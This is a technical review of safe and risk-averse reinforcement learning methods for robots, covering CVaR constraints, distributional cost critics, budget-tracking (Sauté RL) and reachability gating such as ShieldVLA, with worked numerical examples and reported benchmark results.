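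*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) uses the same family of curves to estimate CVaR itself. The method outperformed the plain tail average in simulations where extreme costs were scarce. But it estimates its gradient by finite differences, comparing results under slightly different parameters, which is practical only for policies with far fewer parameters than a neural network that controls a robot.

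### Methods that constrain something else

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, work with a whole family of risk measures. For a loss Z, each has the form

min over t of { t + E[g(Z − t)] },

where the function g sets how heavily losses above t count. Choosing g(x) = x₊/α gives CVaR. For any fixed t, the problem becomes ordinary constrained reinforcement learning with altered rewards, so a developer can wrap the method around an existing algorithm such as PPO. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, solving their Lagrangian solves the original constrained problem exactly. They point out that earlier work, including that of Chow and colleagues, had not established such a link.

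This result comes from applying the risk measure to individual steps instead of whole episodes. The difference is large when each step costs 0 or 1. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, the 90/10 policy and the policy that always costs 10 both have a violation on 1% of their steps. The worst tenth of steps has an average cost of 0.1 under either policy, or 100 when scaled to a full episode, so a constraint on this measure cannot distinguish them. When violations occur on less than a fraction α of steps, the constraint is equivalent to keeping the mean episode cost below αd.

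*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) keeps the constraint on the mean cost and adds a penalty for uncertainty. It trains five critics, each on a different random selection of the data, to predict an action's expected future cost. Where their predictions differ, the policy update treats the action as more costly. The penalty's size comes from the Bachelier formula, an option-pricing tool that gives the expected amount by which a Gaussian quantity exceeds a reference level. In BCPPO that level moves with the critics' average, so the formula reduces to a constant times the standard deviation of their predictions.

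Hou and colleagues state that this disagreement is not a tail probability and that the method offers no safety guarantee. Critics that have learned the 90/10 policy well should all predict a mean cost of 10 at the start of an episode, so the penalty would be close to zero even though one episode in ten has a cost of 100. At the default settings, the constant is also only about 0.002, so the critics' predictions would need a standard deviation of several hundred to count as much as one unit of expected cost. The penalty has no effect when λ is zero. In 175 runs across five tasks, no competing method achieved both a higher mean return and a lower mean CVaR on any task, but better prediction or control of the mean could have contributed to that result as much as the penalty did.

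### When all the worst episodes fail alike

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) studied policies trained to maximize the CVaR of return, the average return of the worst fraction α of episodes, without a separate safety cost. They found a problem with the standard CVaR gradient that is more serious than its noise.

One test is the Guarded Maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts 1 point, up to a total of 32. The shortest route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts 32 points on average when present. This route gives the best mean return, but a longer one around the zone gives the best CVaR.

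An untrained policy mostly wanders, and in about 90% of episodes it meets neither the guard nor the target. These episodes all have the same low return. With α = 0.05, the gradient uses only the worst 5% of episodes, whose returns all equal VaR. Because the gradient depends on the difference between each return and VaR, it is zero. The few episodes that reach the target by the long route are outside the tail, so they don't affect the update, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success".

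They also prove that the problem can persist. Suppose the worst fraction β of a policy's episodes all have the same return, and β is larger than α. To get any signal, a batch must by luck contain so few of these episodes that they fill less than a fraction α of it. The probability of this happening even once in n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

Without a signal, the policy does not change, so the next batch has the same probability of producing one. With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, the probability that a million updates produce any signal is below one in ten million.

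A policy with a separate safety constraint has some protection, because every episode still contributes to the gradient of the mean return, but progress on safety can still stall. For the 90/10 policy with α = 0.05, VaR is 100 and every episode in the tail costs exactly 100, so the CVaR gradient is zero. CVaR is above its limit, so λ keeps rising, but it has no effect while it multiplies a zero gradient. In batches of 100 episodes, about one in 17 contains five or fewer costly episodes. The estimated VaR then drops to 0, the gradient is no longer zero, and the large λ causes a sudden, strong policy update. Such batches are rarer when the batch size is larger, so the stall lasts longer.

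Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first, which they call soft risk, starts training with a tail fraction of 1, so all episodes count, and gradually lowers the fraction to the target α. By the time the tail is narrow, the policy has learned to reach the goal, and its worst episodes no longer all look the same.

The other part is a sampler that chooses difficult conditions for the training episodes. In the maze, it can make the guard appear more often or charge a higher fee. It uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the sampling toward the conditions that produced the worst returns, and importance weights correct the gradient for this shift. The sampler keeps exposing the policy to dangerous conditions even while soft risk lets successful episodes count. It also saves data. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail would cut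 the variance of the gradient to at most a fraction α of its usual value, which makes up for the episodes that CVaR training discards.

In the maze, the standard CVaR method failed completely, while CeSoR learned the long route. In a driving task, the policy trained on mean return had an accident, and the standard CVaR policy stayed too far behind the car in front. CeSoR followed at a shorter but safe distance. In a server allocation task, CeSoR handled an exceptional peak in demand with fewer servers than the standard CVaR policy. Across the three tasks, CeSoR learned faster than the standard method and achieved a better CVaR and mean, with α as low as 0.01.

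The sampler requires control over the training conditions. A simulator for household robots can generate harder rooms on request, but someone training on a real robot may have little control over the conditions. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* and proposed mixing two policies instead. One learns from all stored episodes to maximize the mean return, and the other learns caution from the CVaR gradient. A learned weight sets each policy's influence in a given state. In a version of the maze, the cautious policy mattered mainly near the start, where the routes divide. The approach suits tasks in which caution changes only a few decisions.

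### Learning from quantiles

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, found a way to use all episodes without controlling the environment. They start from the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. For returns, the bad tail lies at the low end, and their objective is

(1 − ω) CVaR + ω × (the average of the β-quantiles, with β from 0 to α),

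where ω is between 0 and 1. The two terms have the same value, so mixing them does not change the goal. It changes how the algorithm estimates the gradient. The CVaR term still relies on the worst episodes, but the algorithm can learn the quantile term one step at a time.

A network predicts the quantiles of future return for each state. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward to a randomly chosen quantile for the next state and compares the sum with its prediction for the current state. It raises the prediction slightly if the sum is higher and lowers it if the sum is lower. For the 5% quantile, downward corrections are nineteen times as large as upward ones, so the prediction settles where 5% of outcomes fall below it. Every step of every episode provides such a comparison, including the steps of successful episodes that the standard CVaR gradient would discard.

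Luo and Delage tested the method in tasks where they could check whether the policy had chosen the cautious option. It improved substantially on the standard CVaR gradient and consistently outperformed the other methods they tested. Like CeSoR, it maximizes the CVaR of return, so the results do not show how well it would enforce a budget on a separate safety cost.

Other recent methods spread the tail objective over the steps of an episode. Luo and Delage describe one called return capping, which gives no credit for return above VaR and splits the rest into step-by-step rewards. The same idea applies to costs. Since (C − ν)₊ equals max(C, ν) − ν, a step's cost can count as zero until the running total reaches ν and in full after that. An ordinary cost critic can learn from this signal if its input includes the running total. But the critic predicts the average excess over only one threshold,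 which moves whenever the policy changes.

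## How does a critic learn the whole distribution of future cost?

A distributional critic predicts how likely each amount of future cost is, so an algorithm can use its output to compute CVaR or the average excess over any threshold. Like an ordinary cost critic, it learns from single steps.

### From an average to a distribution

An ordinary cost critic predicts Q(s, a), the mean cost still to come after action a in state s. Suppose the step costs c and leads to state s′, where the policy chooses action a′. The algorithm then moves Q(s, a) toward the target

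c + γQ(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor, often 0.99. The target contains the critic's own prediction for the rest of the episode, so learning does not have to wait for the episode to end. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

Now let Z(s, a) be the random future cost, of which Q(s, a) is the mean. It has the same distribution as

c + γZ(s′, a′),

so the target is a distribution too. To build it, the algorithm takes the predicted distribution for the next state, multiplies every cost in it by γ and adds c. If the step can lead to several states, their distributions blend in proportion to their probabilities.

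Suppose the first step of the 90/10 policy has zero cost. Nine times in ten it leads to an open room, where the robot incurs no further cost, and otherwise to a cramped corner, where it incurs a cost of 100. Ignoring the discount, an ordinary critic's target is 0 or 100, and its prediction settles at the average, 10. The distributional target has a spike at 0 with weight 0.9 and another at 100 with weight 0.1.

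Repeatedly bootstrapping from a distribution converges to the true distribution if the policy is fixed and each update is exact. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) reviews the theory, which measures the distance between two distributions by the gap between their quantile curves. Each update shrinks the largest such distance between any two sets of predictions to at most γ times its previous size. These conditions do not hold in practice, because the policy keeps changing and a neural network can only approximate the target.

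### A mean and a variance

The simplest approximation keeps only the mean and variance of future cost. Worst-case soft actor critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a tail constraint to the SAC algorithm. Its first version treats future cost as Gaussian and trains separate networks to predict the mean and the variance V(s, a).

The mean has the ordinary target. The variance target follows from the rule that variance equals the mean square minus the squared mean:

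V(s, a) = E[(c + γZ(s′, a′))²] − Q(s, a)².

Expanding the square gives a formula that uses only the step's cost and the two networks' predictions for the next state. In the example, future cost is certain once the robot is in the room or the corner, so the variance there is zero. At the start, the formula gives the policy's full variance of 900, which comes entirely from the difference between the two places. The training loss is the squared error in the mean plus the squared error in the standard deviation.

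To get CVaR, WCSAC puts these predictions into the Gaussian formula that TRC also uses:

CVaR(s, a) = Q(s, a) + (φ(z)/α) × √V(s, a).

Here z is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction α of the area beyond it, and φ(z) is the curve's height there. At α = 0.1, the factor φ(z)/α is 1.755, and the formula gives about 63 for the 90/10 policy instead of the correct 100. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) also states that the Gaussian assumption can fail when costs have a heavy tail or several peaks.

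Learning from single stored steps can lower the estimate further. In the example, a step into the room gives a variance target of 0 − 10² = −100, and a step into the corner gives 100² − 10² = 9,900. Averaged over many steps, these targets give the correct 900. But the loss compares standard deviations, and a negative target has no real square root. If the program replaces negative targets with zero, the predicted standard deviation settles at the average of the square roots, which is about 10 instead of 30. The CVaR estimate then drops to about 27, barely above a budget of 25.

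### Learning quantiles

A quantile critic doesn't assume the cost distribution has a particular shape. It predicts the cost level q(u) at many points u between 0 and 1, and the algorithm trains each prediction with an asymmetric loss, which is u times the difference when the target is above the prediction and 1 − u times the difference when the target is below it.

Luo and Delage train their return quantiles with the same lopsided updates. In the 90/10 example, suppose the prediction for u = 0.95 is between 0 and 100. One target in ten lies above it, for an average upward push of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The other nine lie below it, for an average downward push of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The prediction therefore rises to 100. For u = 0.85, the upward push is 0.085 and the downward push is 0.135, so the prediction falls to 0. The predictions for all u above 0.9 end at 100, so the average over the top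 tenth is 100, which is the true CVaR.

Some critics predict a fixed set of quantiles. OQ-SAC, an algorithm Tetteh and Fleming built for their experiments, predicts 16 evenly spaced quantiles and averages the top four, which amounts to α = 0.25. Dabney and colleagues' implicit quantile network instead takes the quantile level u as an input, so one network can return any quantile. One part of the network converts the state into a list of numbers, and another converts u into a list of the same length. The network multiplies the lists entry by entry and computes q(u) from the result.

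To train the network, the algorithm draws N values of u for the current step and N for the next, and applies the loss to all N² pairs. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) uses such a network for safety constraints. It adds the logarithm of the remaining safety margin to the objective instead of using a multiplier. This logarithm falls without limit as the policy approaches its budget.

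The second version of WCSAC also uses an implicit quantile network. During training it draws u from the whole range, but to estimate CVaR it draws u only between 1 − α and 1 and averages the outputs.

The loss allows the predicted 95% quantile to fall below the 90% one. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions variants that prevent this. CVaR-CPO has such a variant, and the 2026 robot navigation paper adapts it to learn from stored experience.

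### The two versions of WCSAC compared

*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) compared the two versions, first in a toy game about a spy. On each mission the spy chooses how much risk to take. Riskier choices bring more information on average but leave more traces, which count as the cost. In one variant every spy completes 100 missions, so total cost is close to Gaussian. In the other, a spy whose average reward is too low after five missions has to retire, and total cost has two peaks.

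With α = 0.1, both versions kept CVaR within the limit in the first variant, and the quantile version used more of the budget. In the two-peaked variant, only the quantile version stayed within the limit. The Gaussian version met the limit there only for α between 0.7 and 1, where the constraint is close to a limit on mean cost.

The navigation tasks gave a similar result. With α = 0.5 and a limit of 25, the Gaussian version's CVaR was 38 in PointGoal and 63 in CarButton, where a car-like robot has to press buttons. The quantile version had CVaRs of 23 and 20, but its return was about half the Gaussian version's in PointGoal (9.2 against 19.5) and less than a tenth of it in CarButton (0.6 against 7.1).

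The bell curve cannot be the only reason the Gaussian version failed. Yang and colleagues ran both versions with α = 1, which multiplies the standard deviation by zero, so only the predicted mean matters. The Gaussian version still overshot, with mean costs of 40 and 65, while the quantile version averaged 23 and 24. The quantile network seems to have given a better safety signal even when only the mean was used. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may improve exploration and reduce overfitting, but they did not test this.

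A later test was less favorable to the quantile version. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on shorter navigation tasks with a limit of 10 and α = 0.5, and measured a CVaR of 14 for PointGoal1 and 26 for PointButton1. When they kept a quantile critic but computed CVaR with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and a separately learned threshold, CVaR fell to 9 and 13, with slightly lower returns. They suspect that averaging the top quantiles directly makes the optimization harder.

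### From the estimate to the policy

The policy, or actor, learns from the critics' predictions. For states drawn from stored experience, WCSAC changes the policy to reduce

−Q_R(s, a) + λ × CVaR(s, a),

where Q_R is the predicted future reward. A further term rewards randomness in the choice of actions. SAC-Lagrangian has the same loss with the mean cost in place of CVaR. Suppose that one action always leads to a cost of 10 and another to the 90/10 distribution. With λ = 0.1, a critic of the mean gives both a penalty of 1. An accurate quantile critic with α = 0.1 gives them penalties of 1 and 10.

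WCSAC also uses the critic's CVaR estimate to adjust the multiplier λ, raising it when the estimate is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. Because the critic works with discounted costs, the limit must be converted to a discounted one. Yang and colleagues assume that cost accrues evenly over the episode, which turns a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps into 2.5 at γ = 0.99.

The critic's estimates therefore affect both the choice of actions and λ, the weight on safety. If the critic underestimates the tail, λ falls, and training pushes the policy less strongly to avoid the situations that would correct the error. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this in the Gaussian version, whose λ soon settled at a small value in the navigation tasks while the policy was still over the limit.

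SL-SAC, the algorithm in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026), still uses an implicit quantile network to penalize actions, but it adjusts the multiplier λ using the measured CVaR of recent episodes, as in Chow and colleagues' loop. An error in the critic can then no longer make the algorithm treat a dangerous policy as safe. The error can still make it penalize the wrong actions, and a rising λ would make that worse.

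Keswani and colleagues prove that a rule based on CVaR never raises λ by less, or lowers it by more, than a rule based on the mean. The difference depends on α. For the 90/10 policy with d = 25, the mean is 15 below the limit and CVaR at α = 0.1 is 75 above it. But Keswani and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their main experiments. At that level CVaR is only 20, so λ would still fall for this policy, though more slowly than under the mean-based rule.

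SL-SAC also trains six reward critics with random noise in their updates to keep the networks from converging on the same errors. Adding this noise to the cost critic destabilized its quantile estimates, so Keswani and colleagues train that critic without it. SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven of ten tasks, but the mean doesn't show how high costs were in the tail.

Pairing a quantile critic with measured CVaR does not always work. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened it and other methods on PointGoal1, return collapsed and CVaR stayed above about 130. If hazards lie on the way to the goal, few actions are both safe and useful, even when the critic is accurate.

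### Exploring under a tail penalty

A tail penalty can also keep a policy from trying the actions it needs to discover a safe route. McCarthy and colleagues demonstrated this in a version of the Guarded Maze with a separate safety cost. The short route costs 20 if the guard is present and 2 if not, and the long route always costs 4. The limit on CVaR is 5, with α = 0.05. When the guard appears in 10% of episodes, the short route has a mean cost of 3.8 but a CVaR of 20, so the long route is the right choice.

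WCSAC found the long route in only three of ten training runs. McCarthy and colleagues show an example in which the policy took neither route. They reason that the critic overestimated the cost of the long route, so the policy avoided it and never collected the experience that would have corrected the estimate.

ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic) trains several cost critics from different random starting weights. Each critic's quantiles describe chance, such as whether the guard will be there, while disagreement between critics reflects a lack of data. ORAC is risk-averse about chance but optimistic about actions with little data. For each cost quantile, it subtracts a multiple of the critics' standard deviation from their average, and for reward it adds a multiple instead.

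Suppose that, for an untried action, one critic predicts a cost of 4 at every top quantile and another predicts 12. Their average is 8, which is over the limit of 5, and their standard deviation is 4. Subtracting 2 standard deviations, as McCarthy and colleagues did in the maze, gives an optimistic estimate of 8 − 2 × 4 = 0. Once the robot has tried the action often enough for both critics to predict 4, the standard deviation is 0 and the estimate is 4.

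When collecting data, ORAC shifts the policy's usual action a limited distance toward higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic tail cost. The shift weights cost by λ minus the gap between the limit and the optimistic CVaR, with a floor of zero, so reward counts for relatively more when actions look well within the limit. The shift shrinks to zero during training. The loss that trains the final policy doesn't include the shift and uses the critics' estimates without the optimistic correction.

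ORAC found the long route in eight of ten runs with a 10% guard and in all ten with a 15% guard, while WCSAC found it in six. McCarthy and colleagues helped every algorithm by placing a small bonus in a corner of the maze to draw the robot toward the long route. They caution that ORAC does not guarantee safety while it explores. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot could break things while testing an optimistic guess.

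### Rare outcomes and inherited errors

CVaR depends on the top quantiles, which the critic has to learn from the rarest data. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the root-mean-square error over all quantiles is δ, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α. This bound rises from 1.4δ at α = 0.5 to 3.2δ at α = 0.1.

A developer could subtract this margin from the budget, but δ is unknown. Keswani and colleagues kept the full budget, arguing that the critic's training loss quickly became small. A small loss is weak evidence that the critic is accurate, because the loss compares the critic's predictions with targets computed partly from its own predictions.

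A fixed set of quantiles can miss a danger entirely. The highest of 16 evenly spaced quantiles is at u = 0.969, so an outcome with a probability below 3.1% affects none of them. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of an accident at each of 100 steps, and an accident costs 100 and ends the episode. With the plain quantile loss, the critic learns that the last step has zero cost at every quantile. The target for the step before combines a 1% chance of an accident with that prediction of zero, so all 16 quantiles are zero again, and the same happens at every earlier step. At the start of the episode, the critic therefore predicts zero cost, although the robot has a 63% chance of an accident.

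An implicit quantile network can represent the missing 1%, but only one in a hundred randomly drawn values of u falls there, and the network has to learn a sudden jump from 0 to 100. Yang and colleagues found that in the spy game, the quantile version became more pessimistic and varied more between runs as α shrank.

Tetteh and Fleming drew a quarter of each training batch from the costliest tenth of stored steps so that the critic would learn from rare events more often. This can distort the probabilities it learns. Suppose an action has a costly outcome 10% of the time and all such outcomes fall in the costliest tenth. If the rest of the batch is a uniform sample, the outcome follows the action 32.5% of the time in the training data, and the critic will overestimate the risk unless this is corrected. This distortion does not occur when the state and action fully determine the step's cost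 and the next state.

Most implementations smooth the loss's sharp corner by making it quadratic for small errors, and Yang and colleagues note that this can distort the learned distribution. If the smoothing applies to errors up to 1, the distortion is minor when costs run into the tens. It could be large in a driving task that Keswani and colleagues used, where a collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.1.

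Bootstrapping passes errors backward from later states to earlier ones. If every target is too low by b, the prediction at the start of a long episode can be too low by up to b/(1 − γ), or 100b at γ = 0.99. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) reduces this bias with SDAC, an algorithm that uses more of the recorded costs. SDAC builds its targets backward from the end of a recorded run. At each step it discounts the target distribution from the following step, adds the current cost and blends the result with the ordinary one-step target. It then compresses the blend to a fixed number of quantiles to save memory. Weights correct for differences between the current policy and the one that produced the run.

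A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much of the recorded future enters the target. In Kim and colleagues' tests on PointGoal, raising this setting reduced constraint violations but lowered the reward, which they attribute to noisier targets. SDAC computes CVaR by applying the Gaussian formula to a mean and standard deviation calculated from its quantiles, instead of using the quantiles directly, so it keeps that formula's error even when the quantiles are perfect.

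## What do worst-case and almost-sure safety methods do instead?

A CVaR constraint can accept a policy with a few terrible episodes, like the earlier one that cost 100 in two episodes out of 100. Developers who would reject such a policy can turn to methods that go by the name "worst-case" or "almost sure". Those names cover at least four different targets:

- a CVaR with a very small α, such as the average of the worst 1% of episodes;
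- a limit on every episode, so that C ≤ d with probability 1, which mathematicians call "almost surely";
- no violation in any state, at any step;
- good average performance in the worst environment from a permitted set, such as a range of floor frictions or sensor errors.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) treats the limit on every episode and the ban on violations as separate problems with their own algorithms. A policy that never commits a violation also keeps every episode within budget, and a policy that keeps every episode within budget is tail-safe at every α. But a policy can stay within budget and still commit violations, as when a robot incurs a cost of 10 in every episode against a budget of 25. Safety in one environment also doesn't guarantee safety in another, since a robot that has never committed a violation on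 dry floors may slide into things on wet ones.

A total ban is often unattainable, so some researchers relax it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a policy to stay in safe states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The 90/10 policy meets this requirement at δ = 0.1, however high the cost of its ten bad episodes. Wachi and colleagues describe a common shortcut, which is to keep the expected number of violating steps at or below δ. This is sufficient because the probability of any violation is at most that expected number, but it can be very strict. If each violating step has a cost of 1, the 90/10 policy averages 10 violating steps per episode, a hundred times the shortcut's limit of 0.1.

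No finite number of test episodes can confirm that a policy stays within its budget with probability 1. A policy that exceeds its budget in 3% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of staying within it in all 100 episodes of a test.

### A budget the policy can see

A policy that must keep the cost of every episode within a limit usually has to track the cost so far, as a policy under a CVaR constraint does. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example. Going left earns 1 point, does 1 unit of damage and lets the agent choose again, while going right ends the episode. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the mean damage must be at most 5, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability 5/6 every time. Both policies average 5 points and 5 units of damage, but the memoryless policy does at least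 13 units in about one episode out of eleven. Its CVaR of damage at α = 0.1 is about 17.6, compared with 5 for the policy that goes left exactly five times.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, supply the missing memory by changing the environment and leaving the learning algorithm alone:

1. At the start of an episode, set the remaining budget z to 1, meaning that all of d is available.
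2. Give z to the policy as part of the state.
3. After each step, subtract the step's cost divided by d.
4. While z is at least 0, pay the ordinary reward. Once z is negative, replace the reward with a fixed penalty n at every remaining step.

Suppose d = 25 and a robot has already incurred a cost of 20, so z = 0.2. A shortcut that costs 6 would lower z to −0.04. Because costs are never negative, z could not rise back above zero, and the penalties would continue until the episode ended.

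The method needs no multiplier and works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The running tally that Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues used for CVaR starts at ν, an estimate that changes during training. The variable z starts from the budget itself, so a developer can train with randomly drawn budgets and choose one at deployment. Sootla and colleagues trained policies on budgets between 5 and 100, and these policies respected limits of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only at 60.

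Sauté RL argues that a constraint on average cost can hide large differences between starting states. In a double-pendulum task where safety conflicts with performance, CPO and a Lagrangian method prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so the average cost was acceptable but individual costs varied widely. If half of all starting positions lead to a cost of 0 and half to a cost of 50, the average is 25, and in a deterministic environment the same positions are unsafe every time. A household robot's starting state includes the home it is in, so a policy could meet its average budget while being safe in some homes and unsafe in others. Sauté RL applies the same limit from every starting state.

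Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, the best policy for the altered rewards is also the best policy that keeps every episode within budget, provided such a policy exists. Training needs a finite penalty n, however, which brings back a trade-off between reward and safety. With n = 200 and 100 steps left, going over budget lowers the total reward by about 20,000, so an optimal policy would accept a shortcut worth one extra point if the chance of going over budget were below one in 20,000. In the double-pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of over-budget episodes, but values of 10,000 and above brought some back, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

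The penalty is also the same whether a robot exceeds its budget by 1 or by 400. Once the robot is over budget, the policy has no incentive to avoid further harm, though it may have one to end the episode quickly. Its rare failures could therefore be very severe, and CVaR would reflect that.

On a simple pendulum, three algorithms with the Sauté modification kept all test episodes within budget, while their Lagrangian counterparts did not. On the harder Safety Gym navigation tasks, a few episodes still went over budget. Sootla and colleagues also tried a CVaR constraint with α = 0.01 to approximate the almost-sure limit. It failed on a robot-arm task. In navigation, it came fairly close to Sauté RL but left a significant number of episodes over budget. As printed, their CVaR formula divides by 1 − α, so α = 0.01 would cover the worst 99% of episodes. They presumably meant the worst 1%, since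 they were approximating an almost-sure limit.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that an almost-sure constraint can cause problems for dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation behind most critics. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests on dense-hazard navigation, neither a visible budget nor the gating described next made a policy tail-safe.

### Predicting the worst moment to come

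Reachability methods come from control theory and aim at the ban on violations. They start from a safety margin ℓ(s), which is positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. An ordinary cost critic adds up future costs, whereas a reachability critic predicts the lowest margin still to come if the robot acts as safely as it can. Its update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]}.

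Suppose a robot rolling toward a stove can no longer stop, and its margins over the next three steps are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. Without discounting, the critic's value is −0.1 at all three steps, so it serves as a warning while the robot is still at a safe distance. If the robot could brake after the first step, the value at that step would be positive.

A gate then uses the critic's safety value to set what the policy learns from each state. Where the value is above a threshold, the policy learns only to earn reward. Elsewhere, it learns only to raise the safety value and so return to safety. A Lagrangian method weighs reward against cost in every state, even when the robot is in the middle of an empty room.

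The critic takes the minimum margin over time, but the expectation E in its update averages over random outcomes. If the open room has a margin of 1 and the cramped corner a margin of −1, the 90/10 policy's value at the start is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the gate treats the start as safe although one episode in ten goes badly. The minimum also ignores how long a violation lasts, so one touch has the same value as a hundred touches of the same severity.

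*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) combines reachability with a visible budget. Its method checks whether a state is feasible given the remaining budget, so the same narrow hallway can be acceptable early in an episode but not later.

### ShieldVLA

Tayal and Nambi's ShieldVLA applied a reachability gate to vision-language-action policies in September 2026. These policies take images as input, and the individual frames have no safety-margin labels, so ShieldVLA uses a separate vision-language model to score every training frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. It combines the scores and calibrates them against one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

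The critic and the policy train together. The strength of the push toward safety rises when mean episode cost is over a limit and falls when it is under, just as λ does, so the method still depends partly on average cost. The gate is used only during training.

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduced cumulative cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, Zhang and colleagues' expected-cost method. They count an episode as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without a violation, so the success rates are lower than those Zhang and colleagues published. The last column is calculated from the mean costs.

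| Simulated task | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Mean cost, SafeVLA | Mean cost, ShieldVLA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 | 51% |
| Driving a small wheeled robot | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 | 53% |
| Safety-CHORES, finding | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 | 21% |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 | 39% |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 | 74% |

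These reductions average 47% if ShieldVLA's cost in the car task is 1.30, as in the paper's results, and 57% if it is zero, as in one passage of the paper's text. The improvement is substantial either way, but it is smallest for the household robot looking for objects.

These costs are all means, but the success rates allow a rough estimate of the tail. In object-finding, at least 68% of ShieldVLA's episodes had no cost, so at most 32% of episodes account for the whole mean of 1.44. Those episodes must average at least 4.5, and so must the worst tenth of all episodes. CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore between 4.5 and 14.4, above the budget of about 2.3 that Zhang and colleagues set for this task. The same calculation puts SafeVLA's CVaR in these tests at 4.4 or more, so neither policy is tail-safe at that budget.

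Tayal and Nambi also tested the critic without the gate on the wheeled robot, using it as an ordinary penalty in every state. Mean cost was 7.80, compared with 6.90 with the gate and 14.6 for SafeVLA, so most of the reduction came without the gate. The gate mainly improved success, from 33% to 54%. This fits the idea that a penalty applied everywhere makes a policy too cautious.

The safety scores are weak in difficult cases. On hard frames just before contact, the best version ranked an unsafe frame as more dangerous than a safe one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tayal and Nambi state that all their safety claims are empirical, and they ran all their tests in simulators.

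Tayal and Nambi also changed colors and lighting at test time. ShieldVLA's mean cost in object-finding fell to between 0.77 and 1.17, while SafeVLA's rose to between 2.3 and 3.4. They suggest that the critic gives more conservative estimates when uncertainty is higher, so the gate steers the robot to safety sooner. This cannot directly explain the result, because the finished policy has no gate.

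A robot can also have a positive reachability value and still be unable to finish its task. Nguyen and colleagues call an action a "safe dead end" if it passes a local safety check but leaves the policy no chance of completing the task safely. Without changing how the policy is trained, their method sometimes replaces the chosen action with another plausible one from the policy. Across six Safety-CHORES settings, it cut mean cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of ordinary sampling. The 57.5% reduction comes from the best setting, so it is not comparable to ShieldVLA's average.

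### CVaR as an opponent with a limited budget

Training for the worst environment looks very different from training on the tail, but CVaR has a second definition that connects them. Give each possible episode a weight w that multiplies its probability. Then

CVaR = max over w of E[wC], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

The dual form of CVaR is the highest mean cost that can result from changing the probabilities of episodes, with none made more than 1/α times as likely. To reach that maximum, the probabilities of the highest-cost episodes are multiplied by 1/α until they add up to 1, and all other episodes get zero probability. The episodes that remain had a total probability of α originally, so the result is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes.

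For the 90/10 policy with α = 0.1, the ten costly episodes each get a weight of 10 and the others get 0, so the weighted mean cost is 100. When only two episodes in 100 are costly, a weight of 10 raises their share to 20%. The remaining 80% must go to episodes with no cost, so the weighted mean is 20.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended this to individual steps. At each step, an adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next outcome by a factor, and the product of these factors along any episode may not exceed 1/α. The highest mean cost the adversary can cause equals CVaR. A policy with a low CVaR therefore has a low mean cost even if the developer's model is wrong by as much as the limit on the factors allows.

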